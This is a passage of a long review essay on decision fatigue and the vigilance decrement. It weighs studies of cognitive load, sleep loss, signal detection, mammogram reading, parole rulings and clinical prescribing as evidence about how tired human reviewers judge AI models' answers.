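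If the attraction effect grows because people have less capacity for Type 2 thinking, filling their working memory should also strengthen the effect. *Context effects on choice under cognitive load* reports a test of this in which 96 people each made 96 simulated grocery choices, half of them while remembering a telephone number. They found choosing harder with the number, but the decoys influenced them just as much. The experiment had a more than 95% chance of detecting a moderate change, and the data were more consistent with no change than with a change.

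A defender of the depletion finding can reply that depleted people lose motivation, not capacity. *Fast then Slow* (Gaudeul and Crosetto, 2019) provides some support for this, since the attraction effect in its experiment disappeared when people had time and a financial reason to revise their choices. This suggests that people can overcome the decoy when it is worth the effort, but a tired person may not make the effort. For a reviewer, this would mean that a second look removes much of the influence of a tidy layout, but that the reviewer needs a reason to take one.

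### A night without sleep

Engle-Friedman, Mathew and colleagues (2018) also looked for several heuristics at once in people who hadn't slept. For *The role of sleep deprivation and fatigue in the perception of task difficulty*, they kept 20 students awake all night and let 19 sleep at home. In the morning, the students saw an attractive refrigerator with a bad customer review and an ugly one with a good review. Someone who judges by appearance should rate the attractive refrigerator too highly and the ugly one too harshly.

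The sleepless students rated the ugly refrigerator's quality at 3.4 out of 5, while the other students rated it 4.2, but the two groups' ratings of the attractive refrigerator did not reliably differ. Across both groups, students who felt more tired rated the attractive one higher and the ugly one lower. That fits the heuristic account better, but because the sleepless students felt about twice as tired as the others, it partly repeats the comparison between the two groups.

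The students then received a passage with four questions and instructions to answer only the fourth. Ninety percent of the sleepless group missed the instruction and answered all four, compared with 58% of the others. Engle-Friedman and colleagues count skipping the instructions as a heuristic. It also looks like an attempt to avoid effort, but it left students with three unnecessary questions to answer. A third measure was whether students chose harder arithmetic in order to finish sooner, and the groups didn't differ significantly.

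The clearest sign that effort had become less appealing came before any of these tasks, when the sleepless students looked over a 35-page article and estimated that it would take them 129 minutes to read, against 77 for the others. They also rated the article as harder than the others did, but they didn't rate a jigsaw puzzle as harder. With 39 students and so many measures, a few differences could arise by chance. The study also concerns sleep loss, so even a firm result would be weak evidence about a well-rested reviewer who has worked for six hours.

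### After an hour of hard work

Mullette-Gillman, Leong and Kurnianingsih (2015), in *Cognitive Fatigue Destabilizes Economic Decision Making Preferences and Strategies*, directly tested the effect of prolonged work and expected it to make people rely more on a shortcut. Their tired group spent 60 to 90 minutes on a 2-back memory task, while a control group watched nature films and cartoons. Both groups chose between sure amounts of money and gambles before and after these sessions. After exclusions, the tired group had 47 people and the control group had 25.

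A choice might be between a sure $5 and a 25% chance of $50. A coloured slice of a circle showed the chance of winning, so the easy strategy was to look at the slice and turn down a gamble that would probably lose. The more demanding strategy was to multiply 0.25 by $50, which gives $12.50, and see that the gamble is worth 2.5 times the sure amount on average. The researchers designed the gambles so that the chance of winning and the relative value were unrelated, which let them calculate how much of the variation in a person's choices each factor explained.

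The tired group didn't shift towards the easy strategy. The balance between the strategies moved by almost the same amount in both groups for choices about gains, and hardly moved in either for choices about losses. Both groups also chose about half a second faster the second time, so the tired group wasn't hurrying more than the other.

Tired people did become less consistent in how they balanced the strategies. In the control group, a person's balance in the first session predicted their balance in the second fairly well, with a correlation of 0.89 for gains and 0.77 for losses. In the tired group, the correlations were 0.68 and 0.41. People's willingness to take known risks also became less consistent.

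The more likely explanation seems to be that some people relied on the slice more than before and others relied on it less, so the average stayed the same. This differs from the kind of noise in the table. If tired people had been choosing more randomly from one gamble to the next, both the slice and the relative value should have explained less of their choices, but neither measure fell detectably more than in the control group. A team of tired reviewers who changed in different directions could disagree with their own morning standards without favouring tidy answers as a group.

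The finding needs a proper test, because Mullette-Gillman and colleagues noticed the pattern only after looking at the data. Five of their ten comparisons were significant, but only one would remain significant after a strict correction for multiple comparisons, and that one depends on a correlation among about 14 people in the control group. Most of the tired group joined the study in a second wave that had no control group.

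A larger study of depletion found no sign that it makes people choose more randomly or rely more on heuristics. Gerhardt, Schildberg-Hörisch and Willrodt (2017), in *Does self-control depletion affect risk attitudes?*, had 308 people cross out letters under either a simple rule or a demanding one, then choose between lotteries for real money. The depleted group was no more risk-averse than the other group, contrary to one influential economic model, and if anything was slightly less so. Its choices were also no more random and no faster, and Gerhardt and colleagues point out that people relying more on heuristics should have chosen faster.

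The study could detect effects of about d = 0.32, so it is good evidence against a large effect of this task. It is weaker evidence about fatigue, because the depleted group said their task needed much more concentration but weren't significantly more exhausted, and they did about as well on a later test of self-control. A change in risk-taking would also have been hard to interpret, since preferring a safe lottery isn't a mistake. Wiehler and colleagues, whose participants worked for over six hours, also found no sign of time-saving heuristics.

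### The same puzzle fifty times

Another way to check is to give people a long series of reasoning problems. If sustained work pushes people towards heuristics, those who solve the early problems should start giving the tempting wrong answer later on. Raoelison and De Neys (2019), in *Do we de-bias ourselves?*, gave people 50 problems, some built like the bat-and-ball puzzle and some control versions without the trap. People answered each problem twice, first quickly and then without time pressure.

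*Repeated practice and feedback have minimal impact on the bat-and-ball problem* (Raoelison, Janssen and De Neys, 2019) reports that most people stayed biased. Raoelison and De Neys found that the few who learned to correct themselves immediately began to give correct first answers on the problems that followed. The same two researchers then used 100 problems in *Extensive Repeated Practice Cues Intuitive Insight into the Bat-and-Ball Problem* (2019) and found that when people learned, the learning was robust.

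People who had found the solution generally didn't go back to answering "10 cents". This is weak evidence against the simplest version of the fatigue claim, because the researchers were studying learning and had no rested group for comparison. Most participants gave the tempting answer from the beginning, so they had little room to get worse. Those who learned the solution no longer had to deliberate, so tiredness had little to disrupt.

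In *You're wrong!* (Janssen, Raoelison and de Neys, 2020), telling people whether their answers were correct made no significant difference to their performance, on average, beyond the effect of repetition. The few who improved had slowed down more on the trick problems at the start, and spent longer thinking after learning that they were wrong. A reviewer who keeps missing the same kind of error despite experience may therefore be doing so for a reason other than tiredness, in which case rest wouldn't help.

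### When less control helps

Depletion can even improve performance on some puzzles. In *Ego depletion improves insight*, DeCaro and Van Stockum (2017) gave people false equations made of matchsticks, such as IV + IV = IV, and asked them to make each one true by moving a single stick. Most people try to change the numerals, because arithmetic problems usually work that way. The solution is to turn the plus sign into an equals sign by moving one of its sticks, which gives IV = IV = IV.

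Before the puzzles, everyone crossed out letters for ten minutes, and the depletion group had to switch to a more complicated rule halfway through. In the first experiment, with 70 students, the depletion group solved 30% of the puzzles and the control group 9%. In the second, with 124, they solved 12% and 4%. DeCaro and Van Stockum suggest that careful, controlled thinking keeps people searching in the wrong place, while looser associations help them see the problem differently.

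The effect appeared twice, but the second result was barely significant (p = 0.049) and rests on only about 21 solutions in one group and 8 in the other. If the effect is real, it is hard to reconcile with the idea that depletion leaves people stuck with their first impression, because the depleted students were better at abandoning the initial assumption that the numerals must change. A dual-process theorist can reply that insight comes from Type 1 associations, so depletion should help. But the theorist must then specify in advance which puzzles people solve by association and which by deliberation, because otherwise the theory could explain an improvement as easily as a decline.

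The study is a reminder that reviewers can miss some errors because they are concentrating on something else. Someone checking each line of a calculation may not notice that it answers the wrong question. It probably doesn't follow that tired reviewers are better at noticing this.

### Less effort, more than more heuristics

The idea that tired people avoid effort fits these results best, though not by much. The students who had ignored the words attempted fewer logic problems, and the sleepless ones skipped their instructions and expected reading to take longer. These findings agree with the experiments in which tired people turned down work they could have done. The best evidence for a specific shift to heuristics is the attraction effect, but that evidence comes from small studies by overlapping groups of researchers. The idea that tired people become more inconsistent is promising, but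 it rests mainly on a pattern that one team noticed after the fact.

The heuristic account could still be right about reviewing. In the gambling experiments, people who made less effort had no ready-made answer to fall back on. A reviewer usually has one, because the answer on the screen already looks finished and "sound" is the usual verdict. Checking less would by itself let more tidy but flawed answers through, as the heuristic account predicts.

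## Why do people miss more rare errors the longer they look?

Reasoning experiments usually put a trap in every puzzle, whereas most of the answers a reviewer reads are sound. Psychologists have studied the search for rare signals since the Second World War, when British radar operators on patrol aircraft were missing German submarines. The air force commissioned the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) describes his laboratory version of the job, in which people watched a hand step around a blank clock face for two hours and reported its rare double jumps. They missed more of the jumps as time passed, and detection fell most steeply in the first half-hour.

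This fall in detection is called the vigilance decrement. Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, recount that Mackworth could reduce or remove it with a half-hour break, a telephone call or feedback, but not by urging people to pay attention. Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025), in *Beyond detection rate*, recommend a task in which people watch a stream of images, most lasting 800 milliseconds, and respond to the few that last 1,120. In this task, detection falls within about three minutes, which is hard to attribute to the kind of fatigue that builds up over a working day.

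### Two ways to miss more

A reviewer who misses more errors may have become worse at telling flawed answers from sound ones, or may want more evidence before flagging anything. Signal detection theory distinguishes these two explanations. It assumes that each answer gives the reviewer some evidence that it is flawed. Flawed answers give more on average, but some sound answers look more suspicious than some flawed ones, so the theory represents the evidence from the two kinds as overlapping bell curves.

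Sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is the amount of evidence at which the reviewer starts flagging, measured from the midpoint between the curves. A positive c means that the reviewer is reluctant to flag. If the curves have the same width, then

hit rate = Φ(d′/2 − c)

false-alarm rate = Φ(−d′/2 − c)

The hit rate is the share of flawed items that the reviewer flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of sound items the reviewer flags. Φ(x) is the proportion of the area under a standard bell curve that lies to the left of x, so Φ(0) is 0.5 and Φ(1) is about 0.84.

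Suppose a reviewer checks 400 items, of which 20 are flawed, and starts the day with a d′ of 2 and a c of 0. The hit rate is Φ(1), or 84%, and the false-alarm rate is Φ(−1), or 16%. The table compares this reviewer with three tired ones.

| Reviewer | Flaws missed (of 20) | Sound items flagged (of 380) | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh (d′ = 2, c = 0) | 3 | 60 | 84% |
| Less sensitive (d′ = 1.2, c = 0) | 5 or 6 | 104 | 73% |
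| Stricter criterion (d′ = 2, c = 0.5) | 6 | 25 | 92% |
| Approves one item in five unread | 6 or 7 | 48 | 86% |

All three tired reviewers miss about twice as many flaws as the fresh one. But the one with the stricter criterion is right more often overall than the fresh reviewer, because sound items far outnumber flawed ones and this reviewer wrongly flags fewer of them. A manager who tracked only accuracy would think this reviewer had improved.

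The last row shows a third possibility, lapses of attention. This reviewer sometimes stops reading the items but judges the ones they do read as well as ever. A researcher who applied the formulas to these results would get a d′ of about 1.6 and a c of about 0.35, and wrongly conclude that the reviewer had become both less sensitive and stricter.

### Sensitivity or criterion?

Psychologists have disagreed about the cause since they first applied signal detection theory to long watches. In 1963, Donald Broadbent and Margaret Gregory reported that people's criterion became stricter while their sensitivity stayed the same. In the same year, Jane Mackworth and Martin Taylor reported that sensitivity fell.

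In the late 1970s, Raja Parasuraman proposed that sensitivity falls only when items come quickly and people have to compare each one with a remembered standard. In one experiment, some people listened for a tone hidden in a burst of noise, and others for a tone slightly louder than usual, which meant remembering the usual loudness. Everyone reported fewer signals over time, but sensitivity fell only among those who had to remember the loudness and heard 30 sounds a minute instead of 15.

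The loss later looked more general. A 1995 meta-analysis by Judi See and colleagues covered 138 experimental conditions from 42 studies and found an average fall in sensitivity of 0.71, with declines across most kinds of task. (They scaled the effect differently from Cohen's d, so it isn't comparable with the depletion effects.)

David Thomson, Derek Besner and Daniel Smilek objected in 2016 that many of these declines could be an illusion. A stricter criterion should reduce false alarms as well as hits, but in most vigilance tasks people make almost no false alarms to begin with. In an easier job than the one in the table, with a d′ of 4, the reviewer's misses again go from 3 to 6 if c rises from 1 to 1.5, but the expected number of false alarms is below one both before and after. The researcher sees only the fall in hits, which looks like a loss of sensitivity.

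To test this, researchers asked people to spot words for four-legged animals among words for objects. One group also saw lures (animals without four legs) and mistook them for targets often enough to give a usable false-alarm rate. Sensitivity seemed to fall over time when the researchers compared targets with all the other words, but only the criterion had shifted when they compared targets with lures alone.

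Fraulini, Hancock and colleagues (2017), in *A Critical Examination of the Research and Theoretical Underpinnings*, replied that the task was unsuitable for measuring sensitivity and the criterion. They also pointed out that a shortage of false alarms distorts estimates of both equally, so it doesn't justify accepting a change in one and dismissing a change in the other. Klein and Feltmate accept that the illusion occurs but don't think it warrants rejecting every reported loss of sensitivity.

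A newer method varies how obvious the signals are. Someone who has become less sensitive should still catch the obvious ones, while someone whose attention has lapsed will miss those too. Jason McCarley and Yusuke Yamani, who first used this method, found a stricter criterion, more lapses and lower sensitivity. Hemmerich and colleagues report that later studies using it have confirmed only the criterion shift and the lapses. This makes the case for a stricter criterion strong and weakens the case for a real loss of sensitivity. Most of this work uses simple signals on a screen, though, and these tasks don't measure other kinds of lost sensitivity, such as when a reviewer can no longer follow a proof.

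### Why attention fades

Fraulini and colleagues defend the view that attention is a limited supply, which demanding monitoring uses up faster than people can replenish it. Their best evidence is that tasks requiring working memory, in which people compare each item with a remembered standard, are harder than tasks in which everything is on display. Blood flow in the brain slows during both, but more during the memory tasks. It isn't obvious why memory would matter if people were merely bored.

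However, blood flow could also slow because people are trying less hard. A draining supply doesn't easily explain why feedback alone prevented most of the decline in Robison and colleagues' experiment.

Other psychologists think that watching a clock hand demands too little, and that the monotony lets attention slip into doing the task mindlessly or into daydreams. In the ten-minute online task reported in *Examining the association between vigilance and mind wandering*, mind-wandering increased over time, and it increased more in people whose performance got worse. This doesn't show which came first, since people who are doing badly may give up and think about something else. Boredom would explain why making a task more varied or engaging can help, but not why making it more demanding often steepens the decline. *Propensity to intentional and unintentional mind-wandering* says that minds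 generally wander more when the work is easy, but notes that researchers have also observed the opposite.

A year before their paper on sensitivity, Thomson, Besner and Smilek had tried to combine the two views in *A Resource-Control Account of Sustained Attention*. In their theory, people have as much attention at the end of a watch as at the start, but their minds wander unless executive control, the ability to keep a goal in mind and act on it, keeps them on the task. This control weakens over time, so daydreams take up more of their attention. It is less clear why control weakens. One possible reason is that staying on the task means giving up everything else the mind could be doing.

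Luna, Tortajada and colleagues (2022), in *A vigilance decrement comes along with an executive control decrement*, tested whether control and detection decline together. They reanalysed data from 617 people who had worked for 33 minutes without a break. On most trials, people reported which way the middle arrow in a row pointed and ignored the arrows on either side. On one trial in five, the middle arrow was slightly too high or too low, and people had to press a different key. The researchers treated control as weaker the more the neighbouring arrows slowed people down or misled them.

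Control and detection both got worse, as the theory predicts, but the two declines were only weakly correlated (r = −0.14), so one accounts for only about 2% of the variation in the other. People whose control didn't decline still missed more displaced arrows as time went on. The measure of how much each person's control had changed was unreliable, which would make any link look weaker than it is, but on this evidence failing control is unlikely to be the main cause. *Advances in vigilance research*, which Smilek co-wrote (Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek, 2026), still treats the cause of the decrement as unexplained after more than 75 years of research.

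Dual-process theorists can accept that attention gets used up if what runs down is the working memory that Type 2 thinking needs. They can also accept that control fails, because keeping a goal in mind takes working memory too. But a reviewer whose mind has wandered to planning a holiday is also using working memory, and may be doing as much Type 2 thinking as before. In that case, more errors slip through because less of that thinking goes to the answers on the screen. Boredom also fits the theory, since people may stop deliberating when nothing prompts them to, but it doesn't fit the claim about fatigue, because a bored reviewer might do better with harder work.

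Part of the decrement seems to have little to do with Type 2 thinking. Hemmerich and colleagues distinguish executive vigilance, which involves deciding whether each item is a target, from arousal vigilance, which only involves reacting quickly. People get slower over time even when they only have to press any key to stop a counter. Klein and Feltmate also describe a very similar decline in jumping spiders, which presumably have no Type 2 thinking. Caffeine reduces the spiders' decline.

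### Missing rare errors without being tired

People also miss rare targets because they are rare. Researchers call this the low-prevalence effect, and it can occur from the start of a task. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024) summarises a model that Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues use to explain the effect. In this model, people distinguish targets from non-targets as well as they do when targets are common, but they give up searching sooner and want more evidence before reporting a target.

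An alert reviewer who simply wants to be right as often as possible should do the same. If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the best criterion is

c = ln((1 − p)/p) / d′

where p is the share of items that are flawed and ln is the natural logarithm. If half the items are flawed, c is 0. In the example, p is 0.05 and d′ is 2, so c is ln(19)/2, or 1.47. The reviewer would then be right 96% of the time, with only about three false alarms, but would miss about 14 of the 20 flaws. The rarer the errors in an AI model's answers, the stronger this effect should be.

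Alan Baddeley and Peter Colquhoun showed in 1969 that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. People saw a row of six disks every two seconds and reported when one was slightly larger than the rest. Targets appeared in 2% of the displays for some people and in up to 36% for others. People who saw targets more often also made more false reports. Correct and false reports both tended to fall as the session went on, but people's ability to tell targets from other displays didn't change.

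The low-prevalence effect can easily look like fatigue if people discover during the session how rare the targets are. Angus Craig analysed 30 studies and argued that people start out expecting too many targets, then report fewer to match the true rate. The fresh reviewer in the table flags 77 items, though only 20 are flawed. To flag only 20, the reviewer would have to raise c to about 0.95, and would then catch only half the flaws. A rest wouldn't help, because the reviewer would still know that flaws are rare. Fraulini and colleagues reply that Craig attributed this kind of matching to poor training, and that it isn't typical of vigilance studies.

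### A million mammograms

The largest test of a remedy for the decrement in expert readers took place in English breast screening. Two readers examine each woman's mammograms and decide whether to recall her for further tests. Both readers work in batches, usually in the same order. If readers get worse towards the end of a batch, both will therefore be more likely to make mistakes on the same women.

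Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues (2016), in *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings*, therefore used software to randomly assign each batch to be read by both readers in the same order or in opposite orders. With opposite orders, the cases one reader read last were the ones the other read first. The trial ran for a year at 46 centres and included 360 readers and 1,194,147 women.

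Changing the order made no difference. Readers found cancer in 0.88% of the women in the opposite-order group and 0.87% in the same-order group. The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from −0.02 to 0.04 percentage points, which excludes the gain the researchers had designed the trial to detect, one extra cancer for every 2,000 women. In 30 of the centres the second reader could see the first reader's decision, but the result was the same in the 16 where they couldn't.

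The remedy could only work if readers found fewer cancers late in a batch, and there was no sign that they did. In an analysis they hadn't planned, Taylor-Phillips and colleagues found that a reader was about as likely to find a cancer in the fortieth woman as in the first. But the share of women the reader wanted to recall fell from 6.4% to 4.6%, so there were fewer false alarms.

Forty cases take only 20 to 30 minutes, which may be too short for a decrement to show. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues later combined consecutive batches into sessions of up to 200 women, with no break of 20 minutes or more. They also estimated how many cancers the readers had missed by counting those that came to light within three years of screening. Over 200 women, the recall rate fell from 4.7% to 3.2%, and the average time per woman fell from 74 seconds to 55. Sensitivity held steady while the criterion became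 stricter. The readers had long known that cancer is rare, so they can't have been learning this during the session. Their recall rate also rose again after a break, and rose more after a night away than after a short pause.

Taylor-Phillips and colleagues conclude that there was no significant decrement and that readers should be free to work through long sessions without interruption, but their figures are consistent with a small decrement. The estimated odds of finding a cancer change by a factor of 0.998 for every five women examined. Over 200 women, that compounds to a fall of roughly 8%, with a confidence interval from a fall of about 21% to a rise of about 3%. A Norwegian study of 610,104 women found that detection fell by 5% over the first 100 cases, while false alarms fell by 19%. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues suggest that a stricter criterion leads to more missed cancers in Norway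 because readers there start from a different balance between misses and false alarms. That may be right, but the English estimate implies a fall of about 4% over 100 women, so the two studies may not disagree.

Whatever the exact figure, these readers held up much better than people watching Mackworth's clock. A mammogram stays on the screen until the reader has finished, whereas a double jump is over in an instant. The readers also set their own pace, took breaks when they chose and knew that a missed cancer could be fatal. A reviewer checking written answers can often keep the text in view and set their own pace too. But Taylor-Phillips and colleagues think experts can speed up safely partly because they get the gist of an image at a glance, sometimes within a quarter of a second. A reviewer can't check a proof that way, and may miss more errors if they speed up as much as the readers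 did.

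## Do professionals judge worse as the working day goes on?

The best-known evidence that experts judge differently as they tire comes from Israeli parole boards. In *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions*, Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso (2011) analysed 1,112 rulings that eight experienced judges made on 50 days over ten months. Most were on parole requests, and the rest on matters such as removing a tracking device. Each judge sat with a criminologist and a social worker, ruled on about 23 cases a day and spent around six minutes on each. A late-morning snack and a lunch break split the day into three sessions.

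At the start of a session, the judges granted about 65% of requests. The share fell almost to zero by the end and returned to about 65% after the break. All eight judges ruled for prisoners more often early in a session than late. Danziger and colleagues suggested that the judges were mentally tired and chose the easier ruling, which was to leave the prisoner's situation as it was. Refusals did take less work, averaging 5.2 minutes and 47 written words, compared with 7.4 minutes and 90 words for approvals.

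The fall was smaller in most sessions than these figures suggest, because few sessions lasted long enough to reach the lowest point. Danziger and colleagues plotted the first 95% of cases in each session. If they had plotted only the first 80%, the fall would have been about 45 percentage points. Nobody knows which rulings were right, so a shift towards refusing wouldn't by itself show that the judges had become less accurate.

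### Who goes last?

Fatigue explains the pattern only if the cases heard late in a session were as strong as those heard early. Danziger and colleagues thought they were, because the order of cases depended mainly on when each prisoner's lawyer arrived, the lawyers couldn't see the hearings, and the judge chose when to take a break without knowing the details of the next case. Prisoners heard late in a session also had about as many previous convictions as those heard early, and were as likely to have a rehabilitation plan.

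*Beware the Lure of Narratives* (Chatziathanasiou, 2022) describes objections from Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard, who interviewed people involved in the hearings, including a judge. They heard that the boards tried to finish all the cases from one prison before a break, and usually left prisoners without a lawyer until last. Those prisoners made up about a third of the cases and won 15% of the time, compared with 35% for prisoners with a lawyer. Weinshall-Margel and Shapard also suspected that lawyers with several clients presented their strongest cases first.

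Legal representation can't explain the whole pattern. Even if every session began with only represented prisoners and ended with only unrepresented ones, those success rates would produce a fall of 20 points, not 65. Danziger and colleagues replied that the effect of case order remained when they took representation into account, and that few lawyers had several clients. But Chatziathanasiou points out that they didn't report how much smaller the effect became. Their evidence that the boards didn't group cases by prison also came from only five of the 50 days.

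### Could a tireless judge produce the same curve?

Glöckner (2016), in *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited*, offered an explanation that works even if cases arrive in random order. A judge who wants to stop for lunch in five minutes might see that the next case looks long, take the break early and hear the case afterwards. Successful requests take longer on average, so judges postpone them more often than unsuccessful ones. Short refusals then fill the end of the session, and the postponed cases raise the success rate at the start of the next one.

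Glöckner simulated a judge who never tires, grants 36% of requests and doesn't start a case that would run past the time limit. The success rate fell during a session in much the same way as in the real data. With five minutes left, 12% of the cases that would succeed were short enough to fit, compared with 46% of those that would fail. The success rate among cases that fit is therefore

(0.36 × 0.12) / (0.36 × 0.12 + 0.64 × 0.46) = 0.13

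or 13%, although the judge's standards haven't changed.

This explanation works only if the judge can roughly estimate how long the next case will take. Danziger and colleagues say the judges had no such information, while Glöckner thinks the thickness of the file could be enough for an estimate. When Glöckner's simulated judge couldn't see ahead and stopped once a case ran over time, the drop was only about 15%. This drop appeared because Glöckner, like Danziger and colleagues, left out the last 5% of cases in each session, which were disproportionately long and successful.

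The simulation may also exaggerate the effect of planning. The figures of 12% and 46% fit bell curves with a standard deviation of 2 minutes, but the real case lengths had a standard deviation of about 5 minutes. With that wider spread, the same calculation gives a success rate of 27% instead of 13%. Bell curves describe case lengths poorly, though, and Glöckner got similar results with a more realistic, skewed distribution.

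The best reason to doubt that fatigue caused the whole fall is its size. Glöckner calculates that a fall from 65% to 5% is equivalent to an effect size (d) of 1.96, about three times the average in published depletion experiments before any correction for missing studies. The psychologist Daniel Lakens argued that if hunger affected people this much, society would fall into minor chaos every day at 11:45. Showing that a tireless judge could produce the pattern doesn't show that the real judges weren't tired, so Chatziathanasiou goes too far in concluding that there is no hungry-judge effect at all.

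More recent data suggest a smaller effect. In *Early Release via Parole and Recidivism*, Meier, Levav and colleagues (2025) analysed 804 other parole rulings from the same setting, made on 82 days between 2005 and 2008. Two of the researchers had worked on the original study. This time they kept the last cases in each session, and they found that the success rate fell from 60% to around 30%. They separated prisoners with lawyers from those without, tested several of Glöckner's predictions, and concluded that neither legal representation nor scheduling was the main cause. Prison officials told them that the prison service had set the order of cases at random, although late vans and lawyers sometimes changed it.

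Meier and colleagues also have rare evidence on whether the late refusals were bad decisions. They used case order to estimate the effect of parole on prisoners whose release depended on when the judge heard their case. Each percentage point added to a prisoner's chance of parole reduced the chance of returning to prison by about 0.6 percentage points. On that estimate, refusing parole late in a session made reoffending more likely. But the estimate is surprisingly large, since only 42% of all the prisoners returned. It also depends on late cases being no weaker than early ones, which is the point in dispute.

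Studies of other courts are inconclusive. *An integrative review on unveiling the causes and effects of decision fatigue* (Choudhury and Saravanan, 2026) describes a study of 39,157 bail and release decisions that found small, inconsistent effects. Meier and colleagues cite a study in which judges were less likely to grant asylum earlier in the day, the opposite of the pattern in the parole hearings.

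### Forecasts and loans

Stock analysts provide the closest workplace match to the claim that tired people use more heuristics and become less accurate. Analysts often forecast the earnings of several companies in one day, and researchers can check those forecasts against the earnings the companies later report. Hirshleifer, Levi and colleagues (2019), in *Decision fatigue and heuristic analyst forecasts*, found that the more forecasts an analyst had already issued that day, the less accurate the next one was. Choudhury and Saravanan give the study's sample as 605,835 forecasts.

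The analysts also took more shortcuts. Hirshleifer and colleagues report that the analysts became more likely to issue a round number, stay close to the consensus of other analysts, and repeat their own previous forecast. A reviewer might similarly give every answer the same middling score, agree with a colleague's verdict, or reuse the verdict from a similar answer.

Analysts choose the order of their forecasts, and Choudhury and Saravanan note that analysts forecast for important companies earlier in the day. The researchers see this as a way of avoiding fatigue, but it also means that the later companies matter less, so an alert analyst might reasonably spend less time on them and copy the consensus. An analyst may also issue many forecasts on a day when a lot of news arrives at once, and would then be in a hurry from the start. The study is good evidence that later forecasts are worse,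 but it's less clear that tiredness is the cause.

Researchers can also check the outcomes of bank loans. In *Quantifying the cost of decision fatigue*, Baer and Schnall (2021) studied 26,501 decisions that 30 credit officers at a large bank made in one month about whether to ease the terms of a customer's loan. The officers each handled an average of 46 requests a day. They approved 40% of requests, so their default was to refuse. For a typical request, the chance of approval was about 36% before 11 in the morning and 4 percentage points lower between noon and two. It had recovered by three, then dropped again after five.

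Baer and Schnall estimated that the officers would have approved 569 more requests if they had kept to their early-morning standards. About 32 more customers would then have repaid, bringing in $509,023. This assumes that approval itself makes customers more likely to repay. Some of the difference in repayment could arise because officers noticed promising signs that weren't in the bank's records and approved those requests.

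Even if the estimate is right, it shows the cost of a stricter criterion at midday. Baer and Schnall didn't test whether the officers' sensitivity had also fallen. The bank's system recorded only when officers registered their decisions, so the researchers had to guess when people had taken lunch. The afternoon recovery looks like the effect of a break, but something else linked to the time of day may have caused it.

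### Which choice is the easy one?

Most workplace research on decision fatigue is about healthcare, and nearly all of it measures what professionals chose without checking whether they were right. A 2014 study by Jeffrey Linder and colleagues found that primary care doctors became more likely to prescribe antibiotics as a shift went on. The usual explanation is that writing a prescription satisfies the patient and ends the visit, while explaining why antibiotics won't help takes more effort.

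Emil Persson and colleagues reported in 2019 that the share of patients orthopaedic surgeons scheduled for an operation fell from about 40% for the first patient of a half-day shift to about 20% for the last. The study doesn't show which patients needed surgery, so the later decisions may have been worse, or the surgeons may have scheduled too many operations early in the shift.

Maier, Powell and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Decision Fatigue in General Practitioners' Prescribing Decisions*, tried to test the idea of an easy option more systematically, using records of 262,456 visits to 2,909 Australian family doctors. They predicted that tired doctors would prescribe more of the drugs that doctors tend to overprescribe, because patients often ask for them, and fewer preventive drugs, which may not come to mind in a visit about something else and which patients may need persuading to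 take. The table compares these predictions with what happened after a doctor had seen 15 more patients.

| Drug | Prediction | Change in the odds of prescribing it |
|---|---|---|
| Antibiotics | More | 8.7% higher |
| Opioids | More | No clear change |
| Benzodiazepines (sedatives) | More | 6.3% lower |
| Statins (to prevent heart disease) | Fewer | 20.9% lower |
| Osteoporosis drugs | Fewer | 25.0% lower |

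Three of the five predictions were correct, and all three results held up in a second set of records from 2000 to 2003. Benzodiazepine prescribing changed in the opposite direction to the prediction in the main data, but not reliably in the second set. The changes were small in absolute terms. Doctors prescribed antibiotics at 12.1% of visits, and an 8.7% rise in the odds increases that to about 13%, or about one extra prescription per hundred visits.

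Patients who come late in the day may also have different problems. Maier and colleagues adjusted for factors such as age and sex, but not for the reason for the visit. If people with a sudden infection take whatever appointment is left, while people who need a routine cholesterol check book a morning visit, antibiotic prescriptions will rise and statin prescriptions will fall during the day, regardless of how alert the doctor is.

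The largest of these medical studies gave different results for antibiotics. *Decision fatigue among military primary care physicians* (Gutman, Eskenazi Anoshi and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,012,297 visits by Israeli soldiers to 317 doctors. Neither antibiotic prescriptions for colds and similar infections nor spinal X-rays for back pain showed a consistent trend over the day. But doctors gave sick leave at 12.4% of visits between 8 and 9 a.m. and at 8.0% between 4 and 5 p.m. Exemptions from duties fell from 7.8% to 5.6%, with a brief rise after lunch. Referrals to an emergency department rose from 2.3% to 3.0% by noon, dropped after lunch and rose again by the end of the day.

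Gutman and colleagues see the changes as consistent with decision fatigue, and those around lunch do fit. But soldiers who wake up ill probably go to the clinic first thing, which would make sick leave more common in the morning even if the doctors judged the same way all day. The study used only the hour of the visit, so it can't distinguish a doctor who has worked for six hours from one who has just arrived.

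The two kinds of decision also need different explanations. With antibiotics, researchers assume that the easy option is to give patients what they want. With sick leave, Gutman and colleagues assume that refusing is easier because it suits the army. Both assumptions may be right, since military doctors have to keep units ready as well as treat soldiers. But if sick leave had risen during the day, someone could have explained that as fatigue too. A theory is very hard to refute if researchers can decide which option was easy after seeing the results.

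### Tired and fresh nurses on the same phone line

Nurses who answer medical helplines are a good group in which to test decision fatigue, because they make similar decisions all day and callers reach them more or less at random. Julia Allan and colleagues found in an earlier study that 150 such nurses gave more cautious advice the longer they had gone without a break. Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues (2025) tested a similar idea on a Swedish helpline in *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare*, and found no evidence of decision fatigue. Their team included Emil Persson, who had led the study of surgeons.

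The study was a registered report, meaning that a journal reviewed and accepted the plan before the researchers could see the data, so they couldn't adjust their definitions or choose the most favourable analysis afterwards. They developed the plan using a separate set of 203,100 earlier judgements. The new data covered 231,076 calls and 174 nurses. On a typical shift of six to eight hours, a nurse took 21 patient calls, about half of them shorter than seven minutes. After most calls, the nurse rated how soon the patient needed to see someone in person, on a five-point scale from "wait" to "immediately".

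Andersson and colleagues used the rational-inattention rule to predict that nurses who found it harder to gather information would rely more on their defaults. They defined a nurse's default as the rating that nurse gave most often to a given type of call, such as chest pain. They also predicted that tired nurses would give higher urgency ratings, because sending a patient to be seen quickly is safe and avoids further questions.

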